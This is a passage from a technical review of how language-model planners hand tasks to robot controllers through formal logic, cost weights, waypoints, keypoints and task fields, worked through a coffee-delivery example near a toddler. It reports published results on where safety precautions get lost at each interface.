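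Results are less reassuring for the kinds of detail that safety precautions need. Rosa and colleagues also used PDDL 2.1 problems, which include numbers, durations and a quantity to minimise or maximise. Their pipeline accepted a file if it was valid, a search program found a plan, and a language model acting as critic approved. It accepted 93 to 100% of the files that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 wrote, but only 7 to 25% matched the reference file. A file can differ from the reference and still be a reasonable version of the task. But the errors with numerical problems included missing starting values and missing or wrong statements of what to optimise. A preference for a slower or gentler plan would go in those statements.

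Adding one sentence to a task can also make planning less reliable. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 constraints for each of two standard settings, stacking blocks and finding a coin in a house. One constraint requires the robot to move the yellow block immediately after moving the red one. Four reasoning models either planned directly or wrote PDDL, PDDL3, LTL or code for a logic solver, and the resulting plans were checked against the correct constrained problem. Adding a constraint roughly halved the success rate. Safety precautions are often added to ordinary tasks in the same way, as one extra sentence. The tests did not involve a robot, and newer models may do better.

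A formula can also have the right logical structure but refer to the wrong objects or actions. In the benchmark by English and colleagues, the best system translated every sentence correctly when placeholders replaced the objects and actions. Its accuracy fell to 46–60% when it also had to match phrases such as "long chair" to names such as `bench`, using the names defined for a warehouse, a traffic system or a rescue scene. The matching used GPT-4.1-mini and older models, so a stronger model might close much of this gap.

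Such errors are hard to find without a reference. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, 86.2% of the formulas passed automatic checks of grammar, consistency and triviality, but only 27.8% had the right meaning. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) points out that verifying the meaning of a formal specification requires a correct formalisation to compare it with, which is what the translator was supposed to produce.

A second language model is an imperfect substitute. When Rosa and colleagues reviewed 24 of their critic's verdicts by hand, they agreed with 13. The critic had accepted three of the seven unfaithful files and rejected eight of the seventeen faithful ones. In *Text2World* (2025), a model checking PDDL domains for semantic errors was right 55% of the time, close to chance. People can do better if they take part in the translation. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports LTL accuracy of 86% when a system resolved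 ambiguities interactively and 44% when it did not.

### Voting and constrained decoding in SELP

*SELP* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) addresses both the translation and the plan. A language model first explains the user's command and paraphrases it in 20 ways. A second model, trained for translation, writes ten LTL formulas for each paraphrase. In a step called equivalence voting, the Spot library groups the 200 formulas by meaning, and the system keeps a formula from the largest group.

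The system then converts the winning formula into a Büchi automaton, a state machine that tracks whether the plan so far can still satisfy the formula. In a method called constrained decoding, the automaton checks each action the planning model proposes. If the action would make the formula impossible to satisfy, the software sets its probability to zero and the model chooses again.

In one example, the robot must not visit landmark A before landmark B, a rule written `!A U B`. The model initially gives A a probability of 0.75, B 0.19 and D 0.04. Going to A first would break the rule, so A's probability drops to zero, and rescaling raises B to 0.76 and D to 0.16.

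They tested the system on 500 simulated drone tasks and 500 simulated tabletop tasks, each with one to five constraints. The safety rate is the share of plans that carry out the command and obey its constraints:

| System | Drone | Tabletop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 37.6% | 30.8% |
| Safety Chip, which asks GPT-4 to replace rejected steps | 84.4% | 73.2% |
| SELP without constrained decoding | 80.8% | 69.6% |
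| SELP | 95.2% | 93.6% |

Voting raised translation accuracy from 88.4% to 98.0% for the drone and from 87.4% to 95.2% for the tabletop. The constraints mostly concerned the order in which the drone visited rooms or the arm moved blocks. "Safety" in these tests therefore means following stated rules, and collisions, spills and injuries weren't measured.

The drone finished all its tasks but obeyed all the constraints in only 95.2% of them. Constrained decoding forces a plan to satisfy the chosen formula, so the violations in the other 4.8% suggest that the formula was wrong.

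Wu and colleagues justify voting by noting that if a translator is right more than half the time, the majority of its outputs is much more reliable than any single one. That holds if its errors are largely independent. But all 200 formulas come from the same command and the same two models, so they can share a mistake. If the command is "take the coffee to Ana", a faithful paraphrase won't mention the toddler. If the vocabulary has no term for speed, none of the formulas can include a speed limit. The vote would then be unanimous even though every formula lacked the precaution.

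Voting reduces random errors, but it can also remove a precaution that only a minority of translations include. Suppose that 30% of the formulas contain the rule about the child, and the rest leave it out but are otherwise the same. A single translation would include the rule 30% of the time. A vote among 200 independent translations would almost never keep it, because most of them would leave it out.

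Later systems also cannot supply constraints that nobody wrote down. *Structured Self-Consistency* (2026) discards invalid outputs on simulated household tasks and then picks the most common meaning among the rest. *Meta-Ctrl* (2026), also tested on a real tabletop robot, guarantees that a plan obeys the constraints supplied to the system.

### What a symbolic plan can prove

Symbols make errors easier to find and prevent. An engineer who reads the coffee formula can see that it has no rule about tilt. Before the robot moves, a plan validator can also work through the effects of each action and check that every action's preconditions will be true when it starts. A schema check on a tool call confirms only that the fields are present and have the right type. Once an engineer has added the precondition about full mugs and the child, it applies to every later plan, however the user words the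 request.

Byrd and colleagues tested this idea on a four-legged robot with an arm. Their system uses symbolic search where it can and a language model where it can't. It checks the language model's proposed actions against hand-written preconditions. On ten real-world tasks, the combined system succeeded every time, compared with 50% for the language model alone and 30% for symbolic search alone. The prompt was the same with and without the symbolic checks. These results measure success on a small set of tasks, but they show that explicit rules can stop faulty actions while keeping the language model's flexibility.

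A proof about a plan applies only to the written model of the world. If a plan satisfies `G (carrying_full_mug -> !near_child)`, then the robot never carries a full mug near the child at any step in the model. The real errand is safe in the same sense only if the robot's perception keeps `near_child` up to date and the `move` skill follows the route that the plan assumes. The proof also can't cover how the robot moves within a step.

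## Cost functions and reward weights

A symbolic step such as `move counter rug` leaves speed, tilt and distance to whoever wrote the skill. A cost function can put them back into the message as separate costs, each with its own weight in the total, `J`:

`J = weight 1 × cost 1 + weight 2 × cost 2 + ...`

For a robot carrying coffee near a toddler, the cost function could penalize travel time, mug tilt and closeness to the toddler. A planner that has identified the mug as full could raise the weight on tilt. The controller would then have a number for how much tilt matters compared with time, but no information about the coffee.

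### Choosing weights, terms or code

The usual starting point for this approach is *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023). A reward is a cost with its sign reversed, so maximising a reward is the same as minimising a cost. The reward in this system has the form:

`reward = − sum of [ weight × size of (measured value − target value) ]`

If a user tells a four-legged robot to raise its body, one term in the reward measures the gap between its current and desired heights. GPT-4 first describes the motion in words by filling in a template, then writes code that sets the weights and targets. A model predictive control (MPC) program then finds the movements that maximise the reward.

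Yu and colleagues' system reliably solved 90% of 17 simulated tasks for a four-legged robot and a robot hand. A version in which GPT-4 could only call ready-made skills solved 50%. These figures measure task success, but two of the difficulties also matter for safety. When GPT-4 wrote rewards for opening a drawer without first describing the motion in words, it often rewarded an open drawer but left out moving the hand to the handle. On a real arm, Yu and colleagues had to add a term for steady movement because the optimiser was finding manoeuvres that the hardware couldn't perform. In both cases a term was missing, and changing the weights of the other terms would not have replaced it.

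Yu and colleagues wrote the list of possible terms in advance, so their system has the same vocabulary problem as PDDL. Later systems let the model write new terms. *CoRAL* (2026), a system for tasks such as pushing and flipping objects, prompts the model to write a complete cost function in code and "choose reasonable magnitudes" for the weights. This removes the fixed list, but the model still has to guess how much each term should count.

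*Hey Robot! Personalizing Robot Navigation through Model Predictive Control* (Martinez-Baselga, de Groot and colleagues, 2024) also has a language model write cost code, this time for a wheeled robot moving among people. Because language models handle numbers poorly, the system asks GPT-4o-mini to rate each term's importance from 0 to 10. The software then divides each rating by the average to get a weight.

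Only the ratios between weights affect which motion has the lowest cost, so raising a term's rating may not make it count for more. The instruction "Be smoother" failed in two of ten attempts because the model raised the ratings for staying on the path more than those for smooth control. Suppose all five ratings start at 5, which makes every weight 1. If the two smoothness ratings rise to 7 and the two path ratings to 9, the average becomes 7.4 and the smoothness weights fall to 7/7.4, or about 0.95.

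They also tested the whole system in a simulated corridor with pedestrians, running each instruction ten times. The robot always had to follow a path, and most runs added another instruction:

| Added instruction | Average speed | Average closest approach to a person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.49 m/s | 0.22 m |
| Drive carefully | 1.38 m/s | 0.15 m |
| You are in a hospital | 1.41 m/s | 0.25 m |
| Keep at least 1.5 m from pedestrians | 1.74 m/s | 1.16 m |

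The robot never collided with anyone, and collision avoidance is a hard constraint that the language model can't change. But the robot came closer to people when told "Drive carefully" than when given no added instruction. The cost function for following a path has terms for tracking, speed, acceleration and turning, but none for distance from people, which would explain this result. Naming a distance worked much better, although the robot still came closer than 1.5 metres on average. The system turned the minimum the user had asked for into a cost to balance against the others.

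### A weight is an exchange rate

Suppose that the robot carrying Ana's coffee minimises this total:

`J = travel time in seconds + w × proximity penalty`

A robot can drive straight past a toddler, which takes 8 seconds and has a penalty of 0.3, or take a detour with no penalty. The detour takes 12 seconds in one room and 20 seconds in another with more furniture in the way.

| | Cost of direct path | Cost of detour | Direct path wins if |
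|---|---|---|---|
| First room | 8 + 0.3w | 12 | w is below 13.3 |
| Second room | 8 + 0.3w | 20 | w is below 40 |

The threshold weight for taking the detour is the extra time divided by the penalty avoided, which is `4 / 0.3` (about 13.3) in the first room and `12 / 0.3` (40) in the second. If the planner sends a weight of 20, the direct path has a cost of 14 in both rooms, but the weight exceeds only the first room's threshold. The robot therefore goes round the toddler in the first room and drives straight past in the second, even though the toddler, the coffee and the danger are the same.

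The planner would need the detour's travel time to choose a suitable weight, but the controller usually calculates it after receiving the weight. A very high weight would avoid the problem in both rooms, but with a weight of 1,000, for example, the robot would travel for ten extra seconds to reduce the penalty by only 0.01.

### Hard constraints

If the planner instead sends a hard constraint that limits the proximity penalty to 0.1, the controller must reject the direct path in both rooms, however long the detour takes.

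Ismail, Arbues and colleagues (2024), in *NARRATE*, had GPT-4 write constraints as well as costs for a robot arm. For an instruction to move above a blue cube without hitting the red and green ones, the cost is the squared distance to a point above the blue cube. The constraint for the red cube is:

`minimum distance − distance to red cube ≤ 0`

The green cube has a similar constraint. In another task, two arms carried a frying pan by its handles, and GPT-4 required the grippers to stay a constant distance apart so the pan wouldn't fall.

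Each task ran 50 times in simulation. Adding constraints raised the success rate for stacking cubes from 50% to 92% and cut collision failures from 48% to 2%. Success on the frying-pan task rose from 0% to 30%, but constraints made almost no difference when the robot had to wipe a pan. The version without constraints had only an objective, which was not required to penalise closeness to other cubes. The results therefore show that stating a precaution helps, but not that a constraint works better than a penalty for the same precaution.

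*STeP* (2026) expresses requirements in signal temporal logic and compares its system with one that has the same high-level reasoning and a similar controller but uses only a cost function. On simulated manipulation tasks with added requirements, STeP completed the task and met every requirement in 80% of runs, compared with 20% for the cost-only system. The cost-only system broke at least one requirement in 55% of runs, and STeP did so in 20%.

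A constraint protects people only if it is correct, and Ismail and colleagues note that nothing in their system verifies the constraints that GPT-4 writes. The robot also needs accurate position estimates. When they moved the stacking task to a real arm, three of ten runs failed because of collisions, which they attribute to position errors of up to about a centimetre. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) adds that a motion predicted to satisfy every constraint can still be unsafe between the moments that the controller checks, or because of delays or an inaccurate model of the robot.

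There may also be no permitted motion at all. If the toddler sits down in the only doorway, every path to Ana may exceed the limit. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) explains that an MPC controller then has no command to send, so a backup controller has to take over. Stopping isn't clearly a safe backup, because the robot could be left holding hot coffee within the toddler's reach.

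Engineers often avoid this problem by softening the constraint, which means adding a cost for the amount by which a motion exceeds the limit. The controller can then always find a motion, but engineers must again choose an exchange rate between that excess and the other costs. The direct path exceeds a limit of 0.1 by 0.2. The robot will avoid that path only if the cost per unit of excess is above 20 in the first room and above 60 in the second.

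A ranking can avoid the exchange rate without leaving the controller stuck. *ASTOR* (2026), which covers optimisation in general, not robots, lets soft constraints have ordered priority levels. On the coffee errand, the controller would first minimise the proximity penalty and use travel time only to break ties. It would take the detour in both rooms, and if the toddler blocked the doorway, it would still find the path with the lowest penalty. However, it would also accept any delay for even the smallest reduction in that penalty.

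Someone also has to decide which requirements are hard. In *U-Define* (2026), a system for planning tasks, users write each constraint in ordinary language and label it hard or soft. The system translates the hard constraints into temporal logic for checking, then back into ordinary language so that users can confirm the meaning. A controller that receives only a list of weights does not receive the hard and soft labels.

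### What a single number merges

A weight or penalty combines several things that a planner may have worked out separately:

- **Severity and likelihood.** A penalty of 0.3 could stand for a 30% chance of a harm rated 1, or a 0.3% chance of a harm rated 100. If the controller's sensors later put the chance at 10%, the penalty should fall to 0.1 in the first case and rise to 10 in the second, but the controller can't tell which case it is in.
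- **Preference and prohibition.** Ana may like robots to keep their distance, while the toddler's parents forbid hot drinks near the child. Both could become a weight of 20, although only Ana's preference should give way when the detour is long.
- **The reason for either.** A high weight on tilt might be there because the mug is full or because the robot's wrist is damaged. Once Ana has drunk the coffee, the first reason no longer applies and the second still does.

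A risk-sensitive cost function built from repeated samples of the model's answers can preserve some of the planner's uncertainty, but the best fixed penalty then depends on how much risk the designer accepts.

### Valid weights and poor behaviour

A language model can return valid weights that make the robot behave badly. *Learning to Probe LLM-Guided Controllers for Hallucinations via Conformally Regularized Prompt Sampling* (Wei, Ornik and Tsukamoto, 2026) calls this a control-relevant hallucination. The term also covers replies in the wrong format. Software can easily detect those, but finding poor weights normally requires running the controller.

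In their tests, a prompt describes the robot's dynamics, start, target and limits, along with a set of priorities. One example gives 2 to reaching the target, 1.5 to arriving early, 0.5 to saving effort and 0.3 to moving smoothly. The language model replies with seven weights for an MPC cost function. After the run, a formula gives a performance score between 0 and 1:

`score = sum of (priority × result) / sum of priorities`

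Each result is also between 0 and 1. The result for reaching the target is 1 if the robot enters the target area at any point. Otherwise, it is lower the farther away the robot stays. The result for arrival time is 1 minus the square of the fraction of available time the robot used. An invalid reply scores 0.

Suppose one set of weights brings the robot to the target halfway through the available time, with results of 0.9 for effort and 0.8 for smoothness. With the priorities above, it scores `(2 × 1 + 1.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8) / 4.3 = 0.89`. Another set puts so much weight on saving effort that the robot barely moves. If its result for reaching the target is 0.5, it scores `(2 × 0.5 + 1.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1) / 4.3 = 0.42`. Both replies contain seven valid numbers, but the second makes the robot perform poorly on the two highest priorities.

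The score has no safety term, so it doesn't measure distance from people or penalise leaving the permitted region. The MPC controller treats the edge of that region as a soft cost whose weight the language model chooses. Only the limits on commands are hard constraints. Weights that briefly send the robot through a forbidden area could therefore score well.

Because each run is resource-intensive, Wei, Ornik and Tsukamoto trained a predictor to estimate the score from the prompt alone. A text encoder turns the prompt into numerical features, and a simple formula, updated after each run, computes a predicted score from them. A sampling method called CERES selects the next prompt to test. It favours prompts unlike those already tested and avoids prompts whose scores seem likely to remain unpredictable even after more tests.

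At first, the predictor explained 12.6% of the variation in scores on prompts kept out of training. After 400 runs, the best version explained 21.3%, and its mean squared error had fallen from 0.0642 to 0.0578. CERES needed 44 runs to cut the error by 9%. A method that picks the most varied prompts needed 51, and random selection never achieved that reduction. When several drones and legged robots ran tests in parallel, the same reduction took 9 rounds with CERES, 18 with the variety method and 187 with random selection.

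CERES makes good use of a small number of tests, but the predictor remains weak. Its final predictions typically missed by about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, while guessing the average score every time would have missed by about 0.27. Its prediction intervals were more dependable. They were meant to contain 80% of the scores and contained between 79% and 81%. An engineer could use the system to choose which prompts to test, but it isn't accurate enough to justify approving weights without a test. The experiments don't measure how often language models produce poor weights.

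### Letting a model tune a certified controller

Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey language models in control systems and favour keeping a certified controller, one with proven properties such as stability. The language model adjusts only the controller's parameters, within set bounds. They consider this the best trade-off between guarantees and capability, while systems in which a model issues motor commands directly have the weakest guarantees. Their argument runs as follows:

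1. The parameters that the model sends are the ideal ones plus some error, and the controller keeps using them until the next reply.
2. If the robot's commands change by no more than a fixed multiple of that error, a limited error causes only a limited disturbance.
3. If the controller would withstand limited disturbances with ideal parameters, the robot also stays within some distance of its intended behaviour with the model's parameters. That distance grows with the size of the error and the time between replies.

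Du and Chan call this a design template rather than a theorem, and acknowledge that nobody can yet reliably bound a language model's error. Software can at least limit the parameters themselves, as it does on Gan and colleagues' stair-climbing robot.

The second step can still fail when a controller chooses between routes. In the first room, the robot goes straight past the toddler at a weight of 13.3 and takes the detour at 13.4. A much smaller change across the threshold would cause the same jump, so no fixed multiple of the error can limit how much the robot's path changes.

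A stable controller can also make the wrong trade. A robot can follow either route smoothly and stop where it should, whether or not a toddler is beside the path. An engineer could require the weight on proximity to be above 40, which would protect the child in both rooms, but not in a third where the detour takes 30 seconds and the threshold is about 73. A hard limit on proximity would protect the child in all three, and the model could still tune the weights on costs that are safe to trade against each other, such as time and smoothness. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues divide the work this way for collisions, and their robot avoided collisions whatever weights the model chose. For hot coffee, the planner or an engineer would have to add a wider limit, like the keep-out region that Kim and colleagues propose for a hot pan.

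## Waypoints and reference trajectories

A planner can decide how much delay to accept to keep the robot away from the toddler, then send the resulting route, instead of sending weights and leaving that decision to the controller. The robot then takes the detour in both rooms because the route includes it. But the controller receives no information about the hazard that led to the detour, and controllers often depart from the paths they receive.

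Nav2's *FollowPath Action* defines the message that passes a path to a controller. It contains the path, the name of the controller, and the names of two small programs that check whether the robot is making progress and whether it has arrived. A newer release adds the name of a path handler and returns feedback on tracking. Neither version has a field for why the path bends, how far the robot may stray from it, or when the path expires.

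### How a controller follows a path

Pure pursuit is a common method. The controller picks a point on the path a fixed distance ahead, called the lookahead distance, and steers along the circular arc that leads there:

`curvature = 2y / (x² + y²)`

Here `x` is how far ahead the point lies and `y` how far to the side. If the lookahead distance is 0.6 metres and the point lies 0.2 metres to the left, the curvature is `0.4 / 0.36`, or about 1.1 per metre, which corresponds to a circle with a radius of 0.9 metres. Only one point of the path enters the formula, so a bend between the robot and that point has no effect on the steering. *Adaptive Lookahead Pure-Pursuit for Autonomous Racing* (2021) describes the resulting trade-off, in which a short lookahead distance can make the robot swing from side to side across the path and a long one can make it cut corners.

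In *Planner–Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation*, Saeed, Saleh and colleagues (2026) measured how far a small model car strayed from its path when the path was all its controller received from the planner. They used conventional planners, not language models. Of these, Hybrid A\* accounts for the car's turning circle and NavFn doesn't. The table shows the largest distance from the path in each run, averaged over five runs on the real car.

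| Controller | Steers by | Hybrid A\* path | NavFn path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated Pure Pursuit | A point ahead | 12 cm | 14 cm |
| Stanley | The nearest part of the path | 9 cm | 9 cm |
| Vector Pursuit | A point ahead and the path's direction | 19 cm | 33 cm |

In one run, the car strayed 55 centimetres in a corridor with a median width of 67 centimetres. All 60 runs in the study, half of them simulated, reached the goal, so reporting only success would not have distinguished this run from the most accurate one. A 15-centimetre gap between a planned route and a hazard might therefore be safe with one controller and unsafe with another.

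A timed path can also set the robot's speed. Points 4 centimetres apart at intervals of 0.2 seconds give a speed of 0.2 metres per second, which would suit a full mug. But the times could be either an upper limit on speed or a schedule to keep. If the toddler blocks the way for three seconds, the reference point moves 60 centimetres farther on, and a controller that minimises the robot's distance from that point will make the robot speed up to reach it, unless an engineer has capped its speed.

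### A detour round a wet floor

Suppose on another errand the planner detects from the camera image that someone has just mopped part of the direct route to Ana. It sends a path that bends around the wet patch. After the robot sets off, someone leaves a chair on the bend.

The robot uses Nav2's form of MPC. Nav2's *Model Predictive Path Integral Controller* describes separate critics, or scoring functions, for staying aligned with the path, for making progress along it and for keeping away from obstacles. With these, the errand could go wrong as follows:

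1. The range finder detects the chair, and the controller adds it to its map. The wet patch looks like open floor.
2. The chair occupies more than 7% of the path, the default threshold at which the controller stops applying the alignment critic.
3. The progress critic still favours motions that reach points farther along the path, and the obstacle critic penalises motions close to the chair. Neither penalises wet floor.
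4. The gap between the chair and the wall is narrow, so the motions with the lowest cost cross the wet patch. The robot takes the coffee across it, rejoins the path and reports success.

The 7% rule is deliberate. Nav2 explains that it lets the robot avoid obstacles while "following the path's intent", but the only intent these critics can represent is progress along the path. An engineer could instead tune the controller to follow paths exactly, in which case the robot would slow down and stop at the chair. It would then also stop on occasions when leaving the path was harmless. The same bend could have several explanations:

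| Why the path bends | If the robot cuts across the bend | The bend is needed until |
|---|---|---|
| The floor is wet | It may slip and spill the coffee | The floor dries |
| A toddler is playing there | It passes the child at its ordinary distance | The child leaves or the mug is empty |
| A rug slows the wheels | It arrives a little later | Somebody moves the rug |
| A box was in the way when the planner looked, but has gone | Nothing happens | It is no longer needed |

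The controller receives the same points in all four cases. Its sensors can detect that the box is gone and that a toddler is present, but not why the child needs extra room. An ordinary range finder won't detect the water.

A map can record the missing distinction. Nav2's *Navigating with Keepout Zones* explains how to mark areas that a robot must not enter. Nav2 keeps one map for planning paths and another for the controller. If an engineer adds the zone only to the planning map, paths will go round it but the controller may still enter it, as in the wet-floor example. If the zone is also in the controller's map, the robot has to pass the chair on the dry side, wait or request a new path. The engineer can also mark an area as undesirable instead of forbidden, which is closer to how most people treat a damp floor.

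In the tutorial, an engineer paints the zones into an image file before the robot starts. For a freshly mopped floor, the planner would need a way to add a zone during the errand, and some program would have to remove it once the floor was dry. A cruder safeguard is to limit how far the robot may stray from its path. Nav2 lets engineers check the controller's chosen motion against such a limit, but a fixed limit would be the same for the wet floor and the rug.

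### Keypoints, contact and grip

Some planners send geometric relations that the robot must maintain while it moves. *ReKep* (2024) divides a task into stages and writes constraints on keypoints, which are marked points on objects. Sub-goal constraints must hold at the end of a stage, and path constraints must hold throughout it. For the coffee, a planner could mark the centre of the mug's rim and the centre of its base, and send this path constraint:

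`horizontal distance between the two points − 1 cm ≤ 0`

This limits the tilt of a mug 10 centimetres tall to about six degrees throughout the movement. The rule `G upright_mug1` in a task plan did not cover the whole movement.

The constraint protects the coffee only if the keypoints are on the right mug. When *ManiAgent* (2025) compared its own system with ReKep, ReKep often placed keypoints off the target object in a crowded scene, and the grasps failed. *From Video to Control* (Zheng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that learn from video, finds a similar weakness in predicted trajectories, poses and subgoal images. People can inspect these targets before the robot acts, but errors in matching them to the real scene can largely determine the result.

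Even perfectly placed points don't specify contact. Li, He and colleagues (2026) note in *ContactMimic* that a humanoid robot wiping a whiteboard moves almost exactly like one waving its hand just in front of the board. In simulation, a leading controller that tracked only keypoints followed the wiping motion with an average error of 3.9 centimetres, but almost never touched the board. When the task was to pick up a box, it tracked the motion more closely than the ContactMimic controller (an average error of 3.7 centimetres against 7.5), but moved the box only 3 centimetres, compared with ContactMimic's 49.

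ContactMimic adds a label for each body part at each moment, set to 1 if the part should be touching something and 0 if not. Li and colleagues also rewarded their controller for correct contact during training, so the labels alone may not explain the difference. In a test that better isolates the labels' effect, they gave a real robot the same keypoints and changed only the label, and its behaviour matched the label in 67 of 70 trials. However, without training examples that paired similar movements with different contacts, the controller tended to infer the contact from the movement and ignore the label.

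A contact label still doesn't specify force. If a planner commands a gripper to close to 7.5 centimetres around an 8-centimetre cup, the force depends on how stiff the fingers and the cup are. The same target could hold a ceramic mug securely and crush a paper cup. If the mug slips, the hand can continue along its path with no tracking error. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own system, which represents a robot hand as keypoints that change brightness on contact and so can't represent grip force or slip.

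Hardware can make up for part of the loss. The robot in *Contact Imitation Interface* (2026) receives only target poses and has no force sensor. Layers of friction tape on its fingers compress against the object, and repeated replanning corrects the hand's position. The tape helps maintain contact but doesn't regulate the force. *VisForce* (Lee and Lim, 2026) adds force information by drawing the current and desired force at each fingertip on the images its policy receives. A real robot hand gripped harder as the desired force rose. It grasped and lifted an egg in 70% of attempts and a toothpaste tube in 80%.

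### The COMPASS task field

*COMPASS* (Han, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is unusually useful for comparing interfaces because it sends the same plan to the same policy in three forms. The robot has two arms and a learned policy that proposes actions in groups of 30, called chunks, which last one second each. The policy is good at handling objects but often picks the wrong one.

Before the robot moves, GPT-6 Astra reads the instruction, examines an image of the scene and writes a task field. This consists of a potential, which is a cost function for single actions, and a memory of the task's progress. The model then plays no further part. An action specifies the gripper's position, orientation and opening, and up to five terms add to its potential:

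| Term | What raises the potential |
|---|---|
| Target | Distance from the goal of the current stage |
| Clearance | Coming within a set margin of the table, a container wall or another obstacle |
| Non-target | Entering the region round an object that the arm must leave alone |
| Orientation | Turning the gripper away from the desired angle |
| Gripper | Having the gripper open when it should be closed, or the reverse |

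The memory records the current stage, the remaining targets, the number of items packed and the retries left, so the policy doesn't need to count. If the instruction is to pack two bananas, the software marks every remaining banana as a non-target once the robot has released the second one into the bag, and the field then steers the arm away from them. A stage ends only when measurements confirm that it succeeded, for example that the gripper has closed on something and lifted it. A failed grasp triggers a recovery stage prepared in advance.

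While the gripper is away from its target, the software keeps a proposed chunk if it meets these conditions:

- The potential at the end of the chunk is not above the potential at the start by more than a small tolerance.
- No part of the movement enters a non-target region.
- If the gripper is already inside such a region, the chunk moves it outwards and never deeper.

Otherwise, the software replaces the chunk with small steps that lower the potential and avoid non-target regions. If such a region blocks the direct line to the target, the software adds a temporary goal to one side. Within about 6 to 8 centimetres of the target, the policy takes control, and the software only keeps its motion inside that space. The software replaced 13% of chunks when the robot packed earphones and 22% when it packed fruit.

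These conditions protect non-target regions more strongly than clearance, because the software checks those regions along the whole movement but compares the total potential only at the start and end. The target term is `½ × (distance / tolerance)²`. With a tolerance of 6 centimetres, moving from 12 to 9 centimetres away lowers it from 2.0 to about 1.1. If the clearance term has a weight of 1, touching the table adds 0.5, for a total of about 1.6. The software would accept this chunk because progress towards the target outweighs the lost clearance, which can happen with any weighted cost.

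### One plan through three interfaces

Han and colleagues compared the interfaces on two tasks, with 15 layouts of each. In one, the robot had to pack three to six objects into a box in a given order. In the other, it had to pack the right number of each kind of fruit and vegetable into a bag.

| Interface | What it does with the plan | Box | Fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language subgoals | Gives the policy a list of remaining objects, updated after each stage | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
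| Waypoints | Moves the gripper to a point near each target, then leaves the policy to act unchecked until the stage ends | 10 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Task field | Checks and corrects each chunk | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

The language subgoals failed even though they listed the next object first, in words similar to those the policy had seen in training. Much of that failure therefore seems to come from how the policy used the message. Waypoints did almost as well as the field on the box task, and chance could easily explain the two-trial difference. They did much worse with the fruit. Once the gripper had reached its waypoint, the policy could still drift towards an item whose quota was already full because, as in the wet-floor problem, nothing it received marked that item as one to avoid.

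The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of information, because the field can also overrule the policy and a sentence can't. A system that queried GPT-6 Astra about every chunk could also overrule the policy, but it failed all 60 trials across four tasks, mostly because it ran out of time waiting for answers. The quality of the plan also matters. On the earphone task, Gemini-4-Argon and Opus 5.5 wrote a valid field every time, but the robot succeeded in only 5 of 15 trials with Gemini-4-Argon and 7 with Opus 5.5, compared with 11 with GPT-6 Astra.

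These results measure success on a few tasks. Packing the wrong item ended a trial, but Han and colleagues did not count collisions, excessive force or other harm. None of the five terms includes grip force, which the policy still sets.

Like other cost functions, the potential field reduces several concerns to one number. It did better than waypoints because it kept targets distinct from objects to avoid and applied that distinction throughout each stage. A list of waypoints with a separate list of forbidden regions, checked just as often, might do equally well. On the way to Ana, either the field or the two lists could keep the robot off the wet patch when the chair blocked its path. But GPT-6 Astra took more than five minutes on average to write a field for the earphone task, using a single image of the initial scene. If the toddler walked in after the model had finished, the field would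 contain no region for the child.

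## How the planner's uncertainty disappears

The goals, weights and paths a planner sends to a controller usually leave out how sure the planner was. On the coffee errand, the planner has to choose between two mugs on the counter. Suppose it gives the blue mug a 0.95 probability of being the right one on Monday and 0.52 on Tuesday. It sends `pick-up mug1` on both days, and the robot reaches for the blue mug in the same way, although on Tuesday it has almost an even chance of bringing Ana the wrong drink.

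### Interface collapse

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, call this loss interface collapse. They describe the planner's state just before it commits as a probability distribution `π` over possible commands, and the interface as a function `Φ` that turns the distribution into one command. Collapse occurs when two different distributions produce the same command:

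`π₁ ≠ π₂, but Φ(π₁) = Φ(π₂)`

This is the definition of a lossy interface again, applied to the planner's doubts instead of to facts about the room. Their example is an agent that has to choose one of three search queries:

| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident choice | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.33 bits |
| Near-tie | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 1.58 bits |

The search tool receives query 1 in both cases. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread. A single command has zero entropy, so Shi and colleagues use the entropy of the original distribution as a simple measure of what the interface removes. The near-tie loses almost 1.585 bits, the maximum for three options.

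A program that sees only the command can't recover the planner's uncertainty, though it may still find other problems, such as a mug that is out of reach.

Shi and colleagues use the term "confidence laundering" for what happens when later components rely too heavily on a shaky decision because it arrives as a well-formed command. On a robot, the term fits best where a person or another model reviews the plan. It fits a motion controller less well, because the controller doesn't judge how reliable a command is and has no input that would make it wait or slow down when the planner was unsure.

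### What a later component can recover

The experiments behind these terms used language agents that answer questions by searching the web, not robots. In the main experiment, a small language model, Qwen-1.5B, answered each question 20 times. Shi and colleagues counted a question as uncertain if its answers differed widely in meaning. A second program then had to identify the uncertain questions from one answer each, with or without extra information.

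The table gives the results as AUROC, the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen uncertain question above a randomly chosen certain one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| What the second program received | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 0.618 |
| The answer and an uncertainty score | 0.667 |
| The answer and a description of the uncertainty in words | 0.785 |
| The answer and part of the first model's internal state | 0.874 |

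So the answer alone gave little indication of how uncertain the model was. The difficulty of the question would not have helped much either, since the model was highly uncertain on 78% of the questions labelled easy and 77% of those labelled hard. In a separate comparison, the later component was less overconfident when it received an uncertainty signal, for every language model tested.

Shi and colleagues argue from such results that a single score holds too little information to convey uncertainty. The table is weak evidence for that, because the second program had to predict only whether one number, the spread of the 20 answers, was above a threshold. A score equal to that number would have separated the questions perfectly, so the low result mainly shows that they sent a poor score. They also acknowledge that using the internal state requires access to the first model's internals, and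 that people can't read it.

### KnowNo and conformal prediction

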